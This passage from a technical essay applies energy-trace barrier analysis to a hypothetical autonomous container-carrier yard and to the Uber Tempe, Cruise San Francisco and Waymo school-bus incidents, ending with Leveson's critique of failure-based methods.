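That limit assumes the person stands still. If the person walks towards the carrier at 1.5 metres per second, they cover part of the distance while the carrier is stopping, and the limit falls to 1.6 metres per second.

| Distance at which the carrier detects a person | Speed limit, person standing still | Speed limit, person walking towards it |
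|---|---|---|
| 2 m, when someone steps out from behind a container | 1.8 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 4 m | 2.8 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| 7 m | 3.9 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 15 m | 6.0 m/s | 4.7 m/s |

At 6 metres per second, the 4-metre scanner gives almost no protection, because the carrier has only 1 metre left for braking after the delay and hits a standing person at about 5.7 metres per second. Even 3 metres per second is slightly too fast, since the carrier can stop within 4 metres only at speeds up to 2.8 metres per second. If a wet surface halves the braking, that limit drops to 2.1 metres per second.

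The carrier would probably also have cameras that can pick out a person much further away, but the limit should not be based on them. Global Mining Guidelines Group's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*, a white paper from a network of mining companies, suppliers and researchers, says that software whose decisions come from machine learning or complex sensor processing is unlikely to reduce risk significantly, and that independent controls should make up the difference. Anderson and Dennis also made no safety claim for their robot boat's image classifier. The cameras may well prevent most collisions in the yard, but the limit has to protect people when the cameras fail to.

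Lowering the speed limit from 6 to 1.6 metres per second lengthens a 600-metre trip from 100 seconds to 375. ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks typically allows only 1.2 metres per second in a restricted area, which Malm and colleagues consider too slow for many outdoor machines. They describe an example site with slow areas at both ends, where the machines can stop within a scanner's 4-metre range. Pairs of longer-range sensors cover the faster area between them, where safety requirements are lower because the protection is needed less often.

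The container yard could copy that layout. If concrete blocks and marked crossings confined pedestrians to 100 metres of the route, the trip would take about 146 seconds, with 83 on the fast stretches and 63 on the slow one. Trucks could still use the fast stretches as long as their drivers stayed in the cab, but the longer-range sensors would have to detect an oncoming truck early enough for both vehicles to stop. If the truck driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s², the truck needs 20 metres to stop, so the sensors must reach at least 35 metres.

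### Lifting and stacking

A container that falls 10 metres lands after 1.4 seconds at about 14 metres per second, so a person underneath has almost no chance of getting clear. The main barrier is a set of mechanical locks that the container's weight holds shut. The locks need no sensors or software, and they are adequate for this energy path as long as somebody inspects them.

Tracing the energy of the containers already in the stack reveals a different problem. A container on top of three others is about 7.8 metres up and stores 2.3 MJ. If a carrier working in one lane misjudges its position and pushes that container off the far side, the container falls into the next lane. It could hit a worker there even if the worker followed the call-in rule, the controller closed that lane, and the carrier stayed out of it. The call-in procedure should therefore also close the lanes on both sides of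 the worker's lane.

Trucks add another energy path. Locks hold a container to its trailer on the road, and the driver has to release them before the carrier lifts. If the driver forgets, the carrier may pick up the truck too. A truck and trailer weighing 15 tonnes would release 441,000 joules if it fell from 3 metres, but only 29,400 from 0.2 metres. Pausing every lift at 0.2 metres gives time to check whether the truck is still attached. Comparing the lifted weight with the booked weight fails when the booking is wrong, but a sensor that confirms the trailer's wheels are still on the ground doesn't depend on the booking.

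### Blocked routes, recovery and maintenance

When a broken-down truck blocks the route, the carrier stops. This is its *fallback manoeuvre*, the action an autonomous system takes to reach a safer condition when it can't continue normally. If the carrier tries to go round, a person hidden behind the truck may come into view 2 metres ahead. The speed limit in the table for that distance is 0.7 metres per second, so waiting is usually better.

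Someone also has to go out to a stopped carrier. Suppose a technician walks 150 metres down the route, works for 15 minutes and walks back, taking about 18 minutes in all. If a carrier passes every minute, the technician is passed about 18 times. The broken-down carrier is also dangerous because it may restart when the fault clears or may still have a container raised. Emergency planning should therefore cover approaching a carrier as well as stopping it. Safe to Work's *GMG releases functional safety guidelines for autonomous mining* reports that the mining group's functional safety guideline calls for procedures on both.

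Maintenance can leave a hazard behind. For example, a fitter might refit a scanner at a slight angle, 0.3 metres above the ground. If it points down, it will detect the ground and keep stopping the carrier, so somebody will report the fault. If it points up by 10 degrees, its beam will be 1 metre above the ground at a range of 4 metres. The carrier will still run normally, so the fault can go unnoticed until the scanner fails to detect someone crouching in the carrier's path.

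### The worksheet

Green means adequate, red less than adequate and blue unsettled, as before.

| No. | Phase | Energy | Path | Target | Barriers | Adequacy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dispatch | Motion of an empty carrier, 40 tonnes | Wheel to body as a parked carrier sets off | Cleaner beside the carrier | Starting horn; scanners | Red: scanners don't cover the sides | Hold the carrier until the cleaner returns its key |
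| 2 | Dispatch | Motion of two loaded carriers, 2.52 MJ together | Head-on collision after both get the same stretch of route | Both carriers; people nearby | Route reservations; scanners | Blue | Test reservations with late, lost and repeated messages |
| 3 | Travel | Motion of a loaded carrier, 1.26 MJ | Wheel to body | Person on the route | Scanners; tags | Red at 6 m/s | Limit of 1.6 m/s where people walk; separate footpath elsewhere |
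| 4 | Travel | Motion of a loaded truck, 1.28 MJ | Truck runs into a carrier that has braked | Truck driver | Brake lights; driver's attention | Blue | Measure how closely trucks follow |
| 5 | Lifting and stacking | Height of a raised container, 2.9 MJ | Container falls from the carrier | Person underneath | Locks that the load holds shut; call-in rule | Green | Keep inspecting the locks |
| 6 | Lifting and stacking | Height of a stacked container, 2.3 MJ | Carrier pushes it into the next lane | Person in that lane | Position sensors; call-in rule | Red | Close the lanes on both sides too |
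| 7 | Lifting and stacking | Height of a lifted truck, 0.44 MJ at 3 m | Truck rises with its container, then drops | Truck driver | Driver releases the locks and presses a button | Red | Pause at 0.2 m and check the trailer's wheels |
| 8 | Blocked route | Motion of a carrier on a detour | Wheel to body | Person hidden by the stopped truck | Scanners; tags | Red | Wait; detour only at 0.7 m/s, with the controller's approval |
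| 9 | Manual recovery | Motion of the other carriers, up to 1.26 MJ each | Passing carrier to body | Technician on the route | Call-in rule; tags | Red | Give the technician a key that closes the route |
| 10 | Manual recovery | Motion and raised load of the stopped carrier | Carrier restarts or lowers its load | Technician beside or under it | Stop command from the control room | Red | Isolating switch at ground level with the technician's own padlock |
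| 11 | Maintenance | Electricity in the battery | Live terminal to hand | Fitter | Isolating switch and padlock; voltage test | Green | None |
| 12 | Maintenance | Motion of the carrier back in service, 1.26 MJ | Wheel to body, past a badly aligned scanner | Next person on the route | Fitter's visual check | Red | Test the scanner with a low dummy 4 m away |

### What a study of one carrier would miss

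An analyst who studied a single carrier, however carefully, would probably miss four of the twelve rows. For example, the head-on collision (row 2) needs two carriers, and the technician walking out to a stopped machine (row 9) is in danger from the other machines, as in the freight yard. The container that falls into the next lane (row 6) is part of the stack.

In row 4 the energy comes from the truck, and the carrier is working as intended. The carrier brakes sharply for a person, perhaps more sharply than a human driver would, and the truck behind runs into it. By the collision formula used earlier for robots and tractors, about 0.81 MJ of the truck's energy can go into crushing the two vehicles. There is some evidence of such collisions on public roads. Malm and colleagues cite reports of 26 accidents involving self-driving cars in California between 2014 and 2017, in which 62 per cent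 of the damage was at the rear. They doubt that this pattern is typical of autonomous work machines, and 26 minor accidents on public roads are weak evidence for what will happen in a port. But the yard also mixes automated braking with human drivers, so the row stays on the worksheet as unsettled.

The truck lifted with its container (row 7) could be classified either way, because the fault lies in the trailer's locks, but an analyst who asked what the carrier might lift by mistake would find it.

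### Barriers that fail together

Most rows list two barriers, which looks reassuring until one sorts them by what they depend on.

| Shared element | Rows | What could defeat it in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanners | 1, 2, 3, 8 | Salt on the windows after a storm; thick fog |
| Carrier's brakes | 1, 2, 3, 8 | Ice or standing water |
| Equipment control system and its radio network | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Loss of the radio signal |
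| Call-in rule | 5, 6, 9 | A visitor who has never heard of it |

The equipment control system appears in seven rows because the tags and the call-in rule both work through it. Although a tag is a device on a jacket and the call-in rule is a conversation with a controller, both depend on a message reaching the carriers to make them slow down or stay out. If the radio network fails, the technician in row 9 loses both protections at once. The carriers should therefore stop automatically soon after they lose contact. A carrier at top speed that waits 2 seconds before treating silence as a fault travels 12 metres in that time and another 15 before it stops.

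A visiting truck driver who climbs down to check a tyre is the person most likely to defeat several barriers. The driver wears no tag and doesn't know about the call-in rule, so only the scanner and the brakes remain to protect the driver. The speed limit in row 3 therefore should not be relaxed just because staff wear tags.

Row 12 also matters more than its position near the bottom suggests, because a fitter who aligns every scanner with the same faulty jig weakens the protection on all six carriers. This is another common cause, like the dirty window on the tractor's scanner.

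### When people meet machines every few minutes

Layer-of-protection analysis normally uses probabilities of failure on demand. Tiusanen and colleagues warn that these probabilities suit only barriers needed about once a year or less. Machines may meet at an intersection every hour or every minute, in which case engineers use the probability of a dangerous failure per hour instead.

The difference is very large in this yard. Suppose each of the six carriers runs for 6,000 hours a year and relies on its scanner to avoid a person ten times an hour. Together they run for 36,000 hours and have 360,000 such encounters a year. Suppose too that a scanner fails dangerously once in a million hours, and that a fitter tests it once a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the scanner is out of action in about 0.3% of encounters. That gives 1,080 collisions a year.

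That answer is absurd because it assumes the carrier keeps hitting people until the annual test, when the first collision would take it out of service. Somebody crosses its path every six minutes, so almost every dangerous fault leads to one collision. The expected number of collisions is therefore 36,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.036 a year, which is about one in 28 years.

Energy tracing doesn't supply a benchmark for judging whether this is acceptable. Tiusanen and colleagues describe one from the railway standards called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among children aged 5 to 15. A single technical system may add no more than 5 per cent of that rate, or 1 death a year per 100,000 people exposed. If 50 people work in the yard and every collision is fatal, each faces a 0.00072 risk of death per year, 72 times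 the benchmark.

A scanner that tests itself every minute would catch roughly nine faults in ten before anyone crossed the carrier's path, bringing the risk down to about six times the benchmark. Moving people away from the route, so that encounters fall from ten an hour to one every ten hours, would then bring the risk well below the benchmark, because the self-test would catch almost every fault before the next encounter. Without the self-test, the same cut in encounters would barely change the risk, because someone would still cross the path of a carrier with a faulty scanner by the next day.

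The calculation covers only sudden faults that a self-test can find. It excludes fog, a tilted scanner and a person lying below the beam, and these may well account for most of the risk.

### Comparison with VTT's checklist

Malm and colleagues compiled a checklist of 17 groups of new risk sources for autonomous mobile machines. They drew on international standards, the literature on driverless cars and VTT's risk assessments of port, mining and forest machines, and discussed the hazards with manufacturers. Comparing the worksheet with this checklist is a useful test because VTT built the checklist without reference to energy.

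The worksheet covers nine of the groups: failures of access control, tags, perception, lockout, remote stopping and load handling, along with unexpected starts, lost or delayed data, and errors in fleet control. It partly covers two more and omits the remaining six. Row 6 includes one result of poor navigation, and row 11 deals with the battery but not with automatic charging.

| Risk source on VTT's checklist | What it could mean in the yard | Why the trace missed it |
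|---|---|---|
| The machine doesn't notice a fire, a collision or vibration | A burning carrier drives on between the stacks | It listed no barrier for a driver who would have smelt smoke |
| Steering fails | A carrier brakes but veers onto the footpath | It assumed that carriers stop in a straight line |
| The machine becomes unstable | A carrier tips over on a bend | It treated height only as a container that might fall |
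| Emergency access | Paramedics wait at a gate that the system keeps shut | It treated gates only as protection |
| Faulty updates, maps or road design | A repainted lane is missing from the carriers' map | It did not ask why a carrier might be in the wrong place |
| Cyberattack | An intruder orders the carriers to move | It assumed that nobody wants the barriers to fail |

Someone else might sort a few of these differently, and a count of 9 out of 17 is weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere. The reasons in the last column are more informative.

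Fire, steering and tipping involve energies already on the list, so a more careful trace would have found them. Tipping shows how easily an analyst can stop tracing too soon. Suppose the carrier's wheels are 4.4 metres apart and its centre of mass is 7 metres up when the load is raised. It tips when its sideways acceleration, v²/r on a bend of radius r, exceeds 9.8 × 2.2/7, or about 3.1 m/s². On a bend with a 10-metre radius, that happens above 5.5 metres per second, which is below the carrier's top speed. With the load carried low and the centre of mass at 3 metres, the carrier can reach about 8.5 metres per second before it tips. The worksheet needs a thirteenth row for tipping, and the carriers need an interlock that keeps them at walking pace while a load is raised.

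With this method, an analyst would also have found the hazard of the shut gate by asking whether each barrier could itself do harm. The worksheet has no column for that question, so it is easy to skip.

Problems with maps, updates and cyberattacks are harder to identify with an energy trace because they have no energy of their own. They cause harm by sending ordinary energy to the wrong place or by removing several barriers at once. An energy trace can show what would happen next, but it gives the analyst no reason to think of these causes. A checklist reminds the analyst to consider them and takes very little effort to use.

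The checklist also has gaps. Malm and colleagues say that they did not consider specific failures of artificial intelligence, and that a particular site may have risks the list doesn't mention. They discuss rear-end collisions in their text, but the list has no entry for them. A general list also couldn't cover the neighbouring-lane hazard, because it depends on how this yard arranges its stacks. The two methods work best with the trace first, so that the analyst looks at the site before reading somebody else's list.

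### Comparison with mining guidance

Mines have combined autonomous and manned vehicles for longer than small ports have, and mining guidance addresses this combination. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* warns that combining autonomous mining with a manned operation may add risks beyond those of conventional mining. Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) argues for analysing the site as well as the machine, because a supplier may follow a sound safety process and deliver a reliable product without having identified every hazard at the customer's mine.

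The guideline lists 13 tools for assessing risk, including STPA, fault trees and layer-of-protection analysis, but not energy tracing. A mining engineer who relied on the guideline would not come across energy tracing, though the omission doesn't count against the method.

The guideline and the worksheet largely agree on physical hazards. Both cover mixed fleets, isolation, loss of communications and the recovery of failed machines. The guideline goes further on what happens after the analysis. Under the guideline, the operator should keep a live log of hazards and assumptions and check the assumptions against operating data, and the system should automatically record each time a safety function acts. For the yard, this would mean measuring braking on wet ground and counting how often people cross a carrier's path, because the speed limits and the risk estimate depend on guesses about these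 two values.

The worksheet also has no column for who is responsible for each barrier. In the yard, three rows rely on the call-in rule, but nobody in particular has the job of telling visiting drivers about it. *ICMM unveils updated safety framework for global mining operations* (Canadian Mining Journal Staff, 2026) reports that the International Council on Mining and Metals' new guide to critical controls gives fuller direction on accountability.

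The worksheet's most serious omission is the number of machines one controller can supervise. The mining group's white paper treats this as a safety question in itself, together with alarms and the operator's attention. Several of the worksheet's recommendations also give the controller more to do. Suppose each of the six carriers meets a blocked route three times an hour, and the controller needs 2 minutes to check the cameras and approve a detour. That takes 36 minutes of every hour. Four requests an hour to close lanes, at 3 minutes each, take another 12. The controller is then busy for a total of 48 minutes an hour, and calls will often overlap. A technician who radios in while the controller is busy may have to wait, or may decide not to wait.

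Each recommendation looked sensible in its own row, but together they create the overload. Making the carriers wait at blocked routes instead of asking for a detour would remove most of the work. The key in row 9 would also help, because a technician who takes it closes the route without calling anyone.

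## Three accidents read as energy traces

The traffic in the container yard is invented, so no accident record can show whether the worksheet missed something important. Investigated events on public roads are a harder test. The energy traces below are new readings of three such events, not the investigators' own.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The times and speeds here come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

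| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the pedestrian | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | None yet | Operator looks down at a phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | Car carries on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Car carries on |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Car carries on |
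| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering round is no longer possible; software holds off braking for 1 second |
| 1 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Operator turns the wheel |

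The car did slow a little before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions. Without them it could not detect that she was crossing, so it treated her as stationary or, when one classification lasted long enough, as traffic in the next lane. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

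The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

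At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If only the delay had been removed, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. If both the delay and the limit had been removed, braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph.

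The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk, its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. For a car of 2,400 kg and a person of 75 kg, the collision formula used earlier gives about 11,000 joules for the initial impact at 39 mph and about 730 joules at 10 mph.

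Those results are probably a little too favorable. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the brake would have come on.

NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show, and looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. NTSB considered such distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, and found that Uber had not recognised or countered the risk. The company could have reviewed video of its operators but rarely did. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety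 plan.

An energy trace lists these findings together. Someone who had read the road signs, the Volvo manual and Uber's earlier procedures could have counted seven barriers between the car and a person crossing the road.

| Barrier on paper | Condition that night | Could it still act 1.2 seconds before impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs against crossing | In place on the median | No |
| Software's ordinary steering and braking | Working, with a wrong prediction of her path | No |
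| Software's emergency braking | Held off for 1 second, then limited | No |
| Volvo's collision warning | Switched off | No |
| Volvo's emergency brake | Switched off | No |
| Operator | Looking at a phone | Yes |
| Second operator | No longer in the crew | No |

The operator was the only barrier left. The table leaves out company oversight because oversight acts only through the operator. That makes it a risk influencing factor, and it explains why the operator was such a weak barrier.

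A trace of the whole test programme before the accident would plausibly have shown this gap. With the Volvo systems off and one person in the car, "operator" would have been the only barrier in many rows that did not depend on the software under test. A study of the software alone would not have covered crew size. An analyst would also have already had reason to doubt the operator, because Alexander and colleagues had warned in 2009 that people supervising quiet automation struggle to stay alert.

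A visit to the road might have drawn attention to the brick pattern on the median, which looked like a footpath but led to no crosswalk. Signs around it forbade people to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

But an energy trace would almost certainly not have revealed that the software erased the pedestrian's track when it changed the label. Finding that takes a detailed study of the software, or a test with someone walking a bicycle across the road. The trace could still have led to the right recommendation, because an analyst can refuse to count unfinished software as a barrier while it is being tested on the road.

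### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. The sequence appears in a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Luu, in notes on that report, writes that the taxi stopped after the impact and then set off again.

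The law firm mainly examined what Cruise had told the authorities, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes. Smart Cities Dive gives the speeds from the technical analysis as 18.6 mph at the first impact and up to 7.7 mph during the pullover. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, incorrectly identified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. As a result, it kept driving when it should have made an emergency stop. Cruise paid for this analysis, even though the findings reflect poorly on the company.

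Pulling over was a fallback manoeuvre, which normally works as a barrier because it gets a car out of traffic after something has gone wrong. In this accident it started a third transfer of energy.

| Transfer | Speed | Rough amount | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan's motion to the pedestrian | Not included here | Enough to throw her into the next lane | The Nissan's driver |
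| Taxi's motion to the pedestrian | 18.6 mph | 2,500 J in the first blow | Earlier braking |
| Taxi's battery, through the motor, to the pedestrian underneath | Up to 7.7 mph | 3,100 J of friction | Staying where it was |

The amounts are estimates for this exercise and assume a 2,000 kg taxi, a 75 kg person with her full weight on the road, and friction equal to 0.7 of that weight. Some of the energy lost to friction would heat the road and her clothing. The injuries can't be ranked by these figures, because a blow and a drag damage the body differently. But 7.7 mph is a misleading measure of the danger because in the drag, unlike the first blow, the motor replaces the energy lost to friction, so the total grows with distance. Over 100 metres it would have been about 50,000 joules.

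A trace that stopped at the first impact would have focused mainly on the Nissan. Cruise's managers similarly focused on the first impact. The law firm found that they were fixated on correcting press reports that the taxi had caused the accident, and did not point out the dragging when they briefed regulators. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before those meetings. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, alleging that the pullover had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The department was right to be cautious about cause, since two cars had already hit her.

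To list this hazard on the worksheet, an analyst only has to record a person under a car that is about to move. People can get there by falling off a bicycle, slipping at the kerb or crawling after a dropped phone. Hardly anyone would have predicted the particular combination of a Nissan, a thrown pedestrian and a taxi in the next lane, but the method already included two relevant prompts. Knox and Eicher's 1992 manual covers whether anyone prevented a second accident, and the standard barrier questions include whether a barrier made the outcome worse. An analyst who applied both to "pull over after a collision" would probably have found the hazard.

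The analyst would then have seen that the taxi's decision to move depended on its own judgement of the collision, made by the same system that had just failed to avoid it. The analysis would not have revealed the three errors Exponent found, or the labelling fault at Tempe, but the remedy doesn't depend on finding them. After any contact with something that might be a person, the car can stay still until someone who can see the ground around it confirms that it is clear.

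A stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise's taxis had drawn complaints about stranded vehicles almost from the start of service, as well as accusations that they interfered with emergency vehicles. The company therefore had a good reason to want its cars out of the road. But using the same fallback for every fault is a poor design. A taxi with a failed camera and no sign of a collision should usually pull over, whereas one that has just hit something soft should not. The worksheet needs a separate row for each case, because pulling over is a barrier in the first but releases the energy in the second.

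### School buses, 2025 and 2026

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm when children get on or off, and other traffic must stop and stay stopped. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, often stopped and then drove on too early. These events were incidents rather than accidents because nobody was hurt.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless taxi came out of a side street on 22 September and stopped beside a bus. The taxi then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the bus's other side.

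Waymo explained the cause of a group of such events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, which is usually considerate driving. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and moved the car to clear the way. The sensors were fully functional and no part had broken.

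Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so a company that counted only injuries would have had nothing to investigate.

The fix did not end the problem. In Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger vehicles, also passed the bus during that stop.

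School Bus Fleet quotes a letter from the Austin school district that counts five violations after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later events are stronger evidence. Audacy reports that NTSB added an incident of 25 March to its investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The query is not a finding of a defect, and Waymo reports no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

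The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In the energy trace, the source is the moving car and the target is a child crossing the road. The stop arm is a symbolic barrier in Hollnagel's sense. The next barrier is the car's own ability to detect a child and brake, which Waymo says in the recall report remained intact.

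That reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because a bus can hide a child until the last moment. A car passing at 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) needs about 10 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If a child steps out from in front of the bus 6 metres ahead, the car hits the child at about 17 mph, even with every sensor working. The rule makes traffic wait so that nobody has to rely on seeing the child in time.

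NHTSA (2026) records that on 23 January a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The stop-arm rule played no part in the collision, so the collision is not evidence for or against the bus fix.

An activity-level trace would take "children board a bus" as the activity, with the bus driver, the children, other traffic and the remote worker as participants. It would then focus on what could set a stopped car moving while the arm is still out. At least two things could: the software's rule about not blocking a bus, and a wrong reply from the remote worker. A study of how the car detects buses could have missed both, because in Austin the car had already stopped for the bus when the remote worker replied.

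The remote worker was also an extra barrier only on paper. In Austin the car was already stationary, so the worker's answer could only keep it there or release it. If the software had kept the car stopped until the arm folded away, asking the worker would not have made the child any safer.

There is unusually good evidence that someone could have raised this in advance. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo a list of questions, published as *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It first asked what part remote assistance played around stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or the remote worker used to decide that a car could proceed. NHTSA was not doing an energy trace, and it already knew about the earlier violations, but it asked about the relevant decision 40 days before the Austin incident, in which the remote worker answered incorrectly.

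The fault that began in August is a harder case. According to Waymo, the rule about priority vehicles had been in the software earlier without causing this behaviour, and a change to a different function caused the fault. A trace done in July might have listed the rule as a possible reason to move off, but it could not have shown that the next fleet-wide update would make the rule dangerous.

### Hindsight

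People who know how an event ended tend to judge it more predictable than it was. Barrier analysis is especially prone to this because the investigator follows the one path that led to harm. Every gap on that path looks like an oversight, even though before the accident it was one of many rows in the analysis table.

Using Uber's records, the NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's test vehicles in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle, 25 times from behind. In none of the 37 did a test vehicle hit a pedestrian, and the stretch of road in Tempe had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. An analyst who ranked hazards by past events would have put rear-end collisions first and might have recommended gentler braking. Collisions with pedestrians would have ranked much higher if the analyst had considered the energy involved and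 the pedestrian's lack of protection, but ETBA has no rule requiring analysts to rank hazards this way.

The one-second delay also looks less foolish in light of the record. Suppose a test car wrongly detects an emergency every 1,000 miles and meets a real one every 100,000 miles. The delay could then prevent up to 100 needless hard stops for each real emergency it makes worse. An investigator looking into a death sees only the real emergency, not the false alarms. Even if false alarms were common, Uber's mistake was to rely on a single unsupervised operator during that second.

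Claims about remedies need the same caution. Fortune reports that Uber told NTSB its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber revised the software after several reviews of its operation and findings by NTSB's investigators, so it already knew how this crash had unfolded. A successful replay shows that Uber dealt with that sequence, but is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians. Volvo's simulation has a milder version of the same problem, since all 20 variations started from the pedestrian's walk in the video.

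An investigator can reduce the bias by working only from documents dated before the accident and keeping every row those documents would have produced, including rows that turned out not to matter. The method did well if "one distracted operator" is one of five serious gaps on that sheet, but if it is one of 80, a busy manager could reasonably have started elsewhere. Giving the documents to an analyst who doesn't know what happened would be better still, though that is difficult with accidents as famous as these.

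Even a careful trace can slip back into hindsight. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One of the faults was that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The school bus trace had already raised the question of what could set a stopped car moving, but that doesn't count as predicting this fault, because nobody had written "police officer" on a worksheet and dated it. An analyst who wants credit for foresight has to write and date the next row now, perhaps for a stopped taxi that sets off across a fire hose or under a lowering railway barrier, and then check it against later events.

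## Accidents without a failed barrier, and the rival method STPA

No part of the Waymo cars had broken when they drove past the school buses. A rule about priority vehicles had combined badly with a change to how the cars predicted traffic. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued for over twenty years that accidents like this expose a weakness in the older methods of hazard analysis. The argument applies to energy tracing as well, and it runs as follows:

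1. Accidents in systems that depend on software often come from unsafe interactions among parts that each work as specified.
2. An analyst who searches for energies and failed barriers does not look for such interactions.
3. The analyst therefore misses causes of accidents.

### How well the objection holds

To support the claim about interactions, Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at an English chemical plant. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave every control unchanged if anything in the plant developed a fault. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at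 a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because every part had worked as specified.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives a larger example, the 2014 explosion at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop when the liquid reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. The liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, so a protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded.

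These cases show that such accidents happen, but not how often. The 2004 paper states, without giving figures, that most software-related accidents are of this kind, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that many losses still come from failed components.

The claim about what analysts look for fits some methods better than others. Leveson mainly criticizes techniques that start from failures or deviations, such as fault trees. ETBA doesn't require anything to fail, and its worksheet has a column for missing barriers. The freight-yard tractor that hit the worker had no fault. At the English plant, an energy trace would have started with the heat of the reaction and led to the cooling water. The missing barrier was an interlock to keep the water flowing once catalyst was in the reactor. The standard question of whether a barrier can itself do harm applies directly to the valve that closed the flare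 line at Moerdijk.

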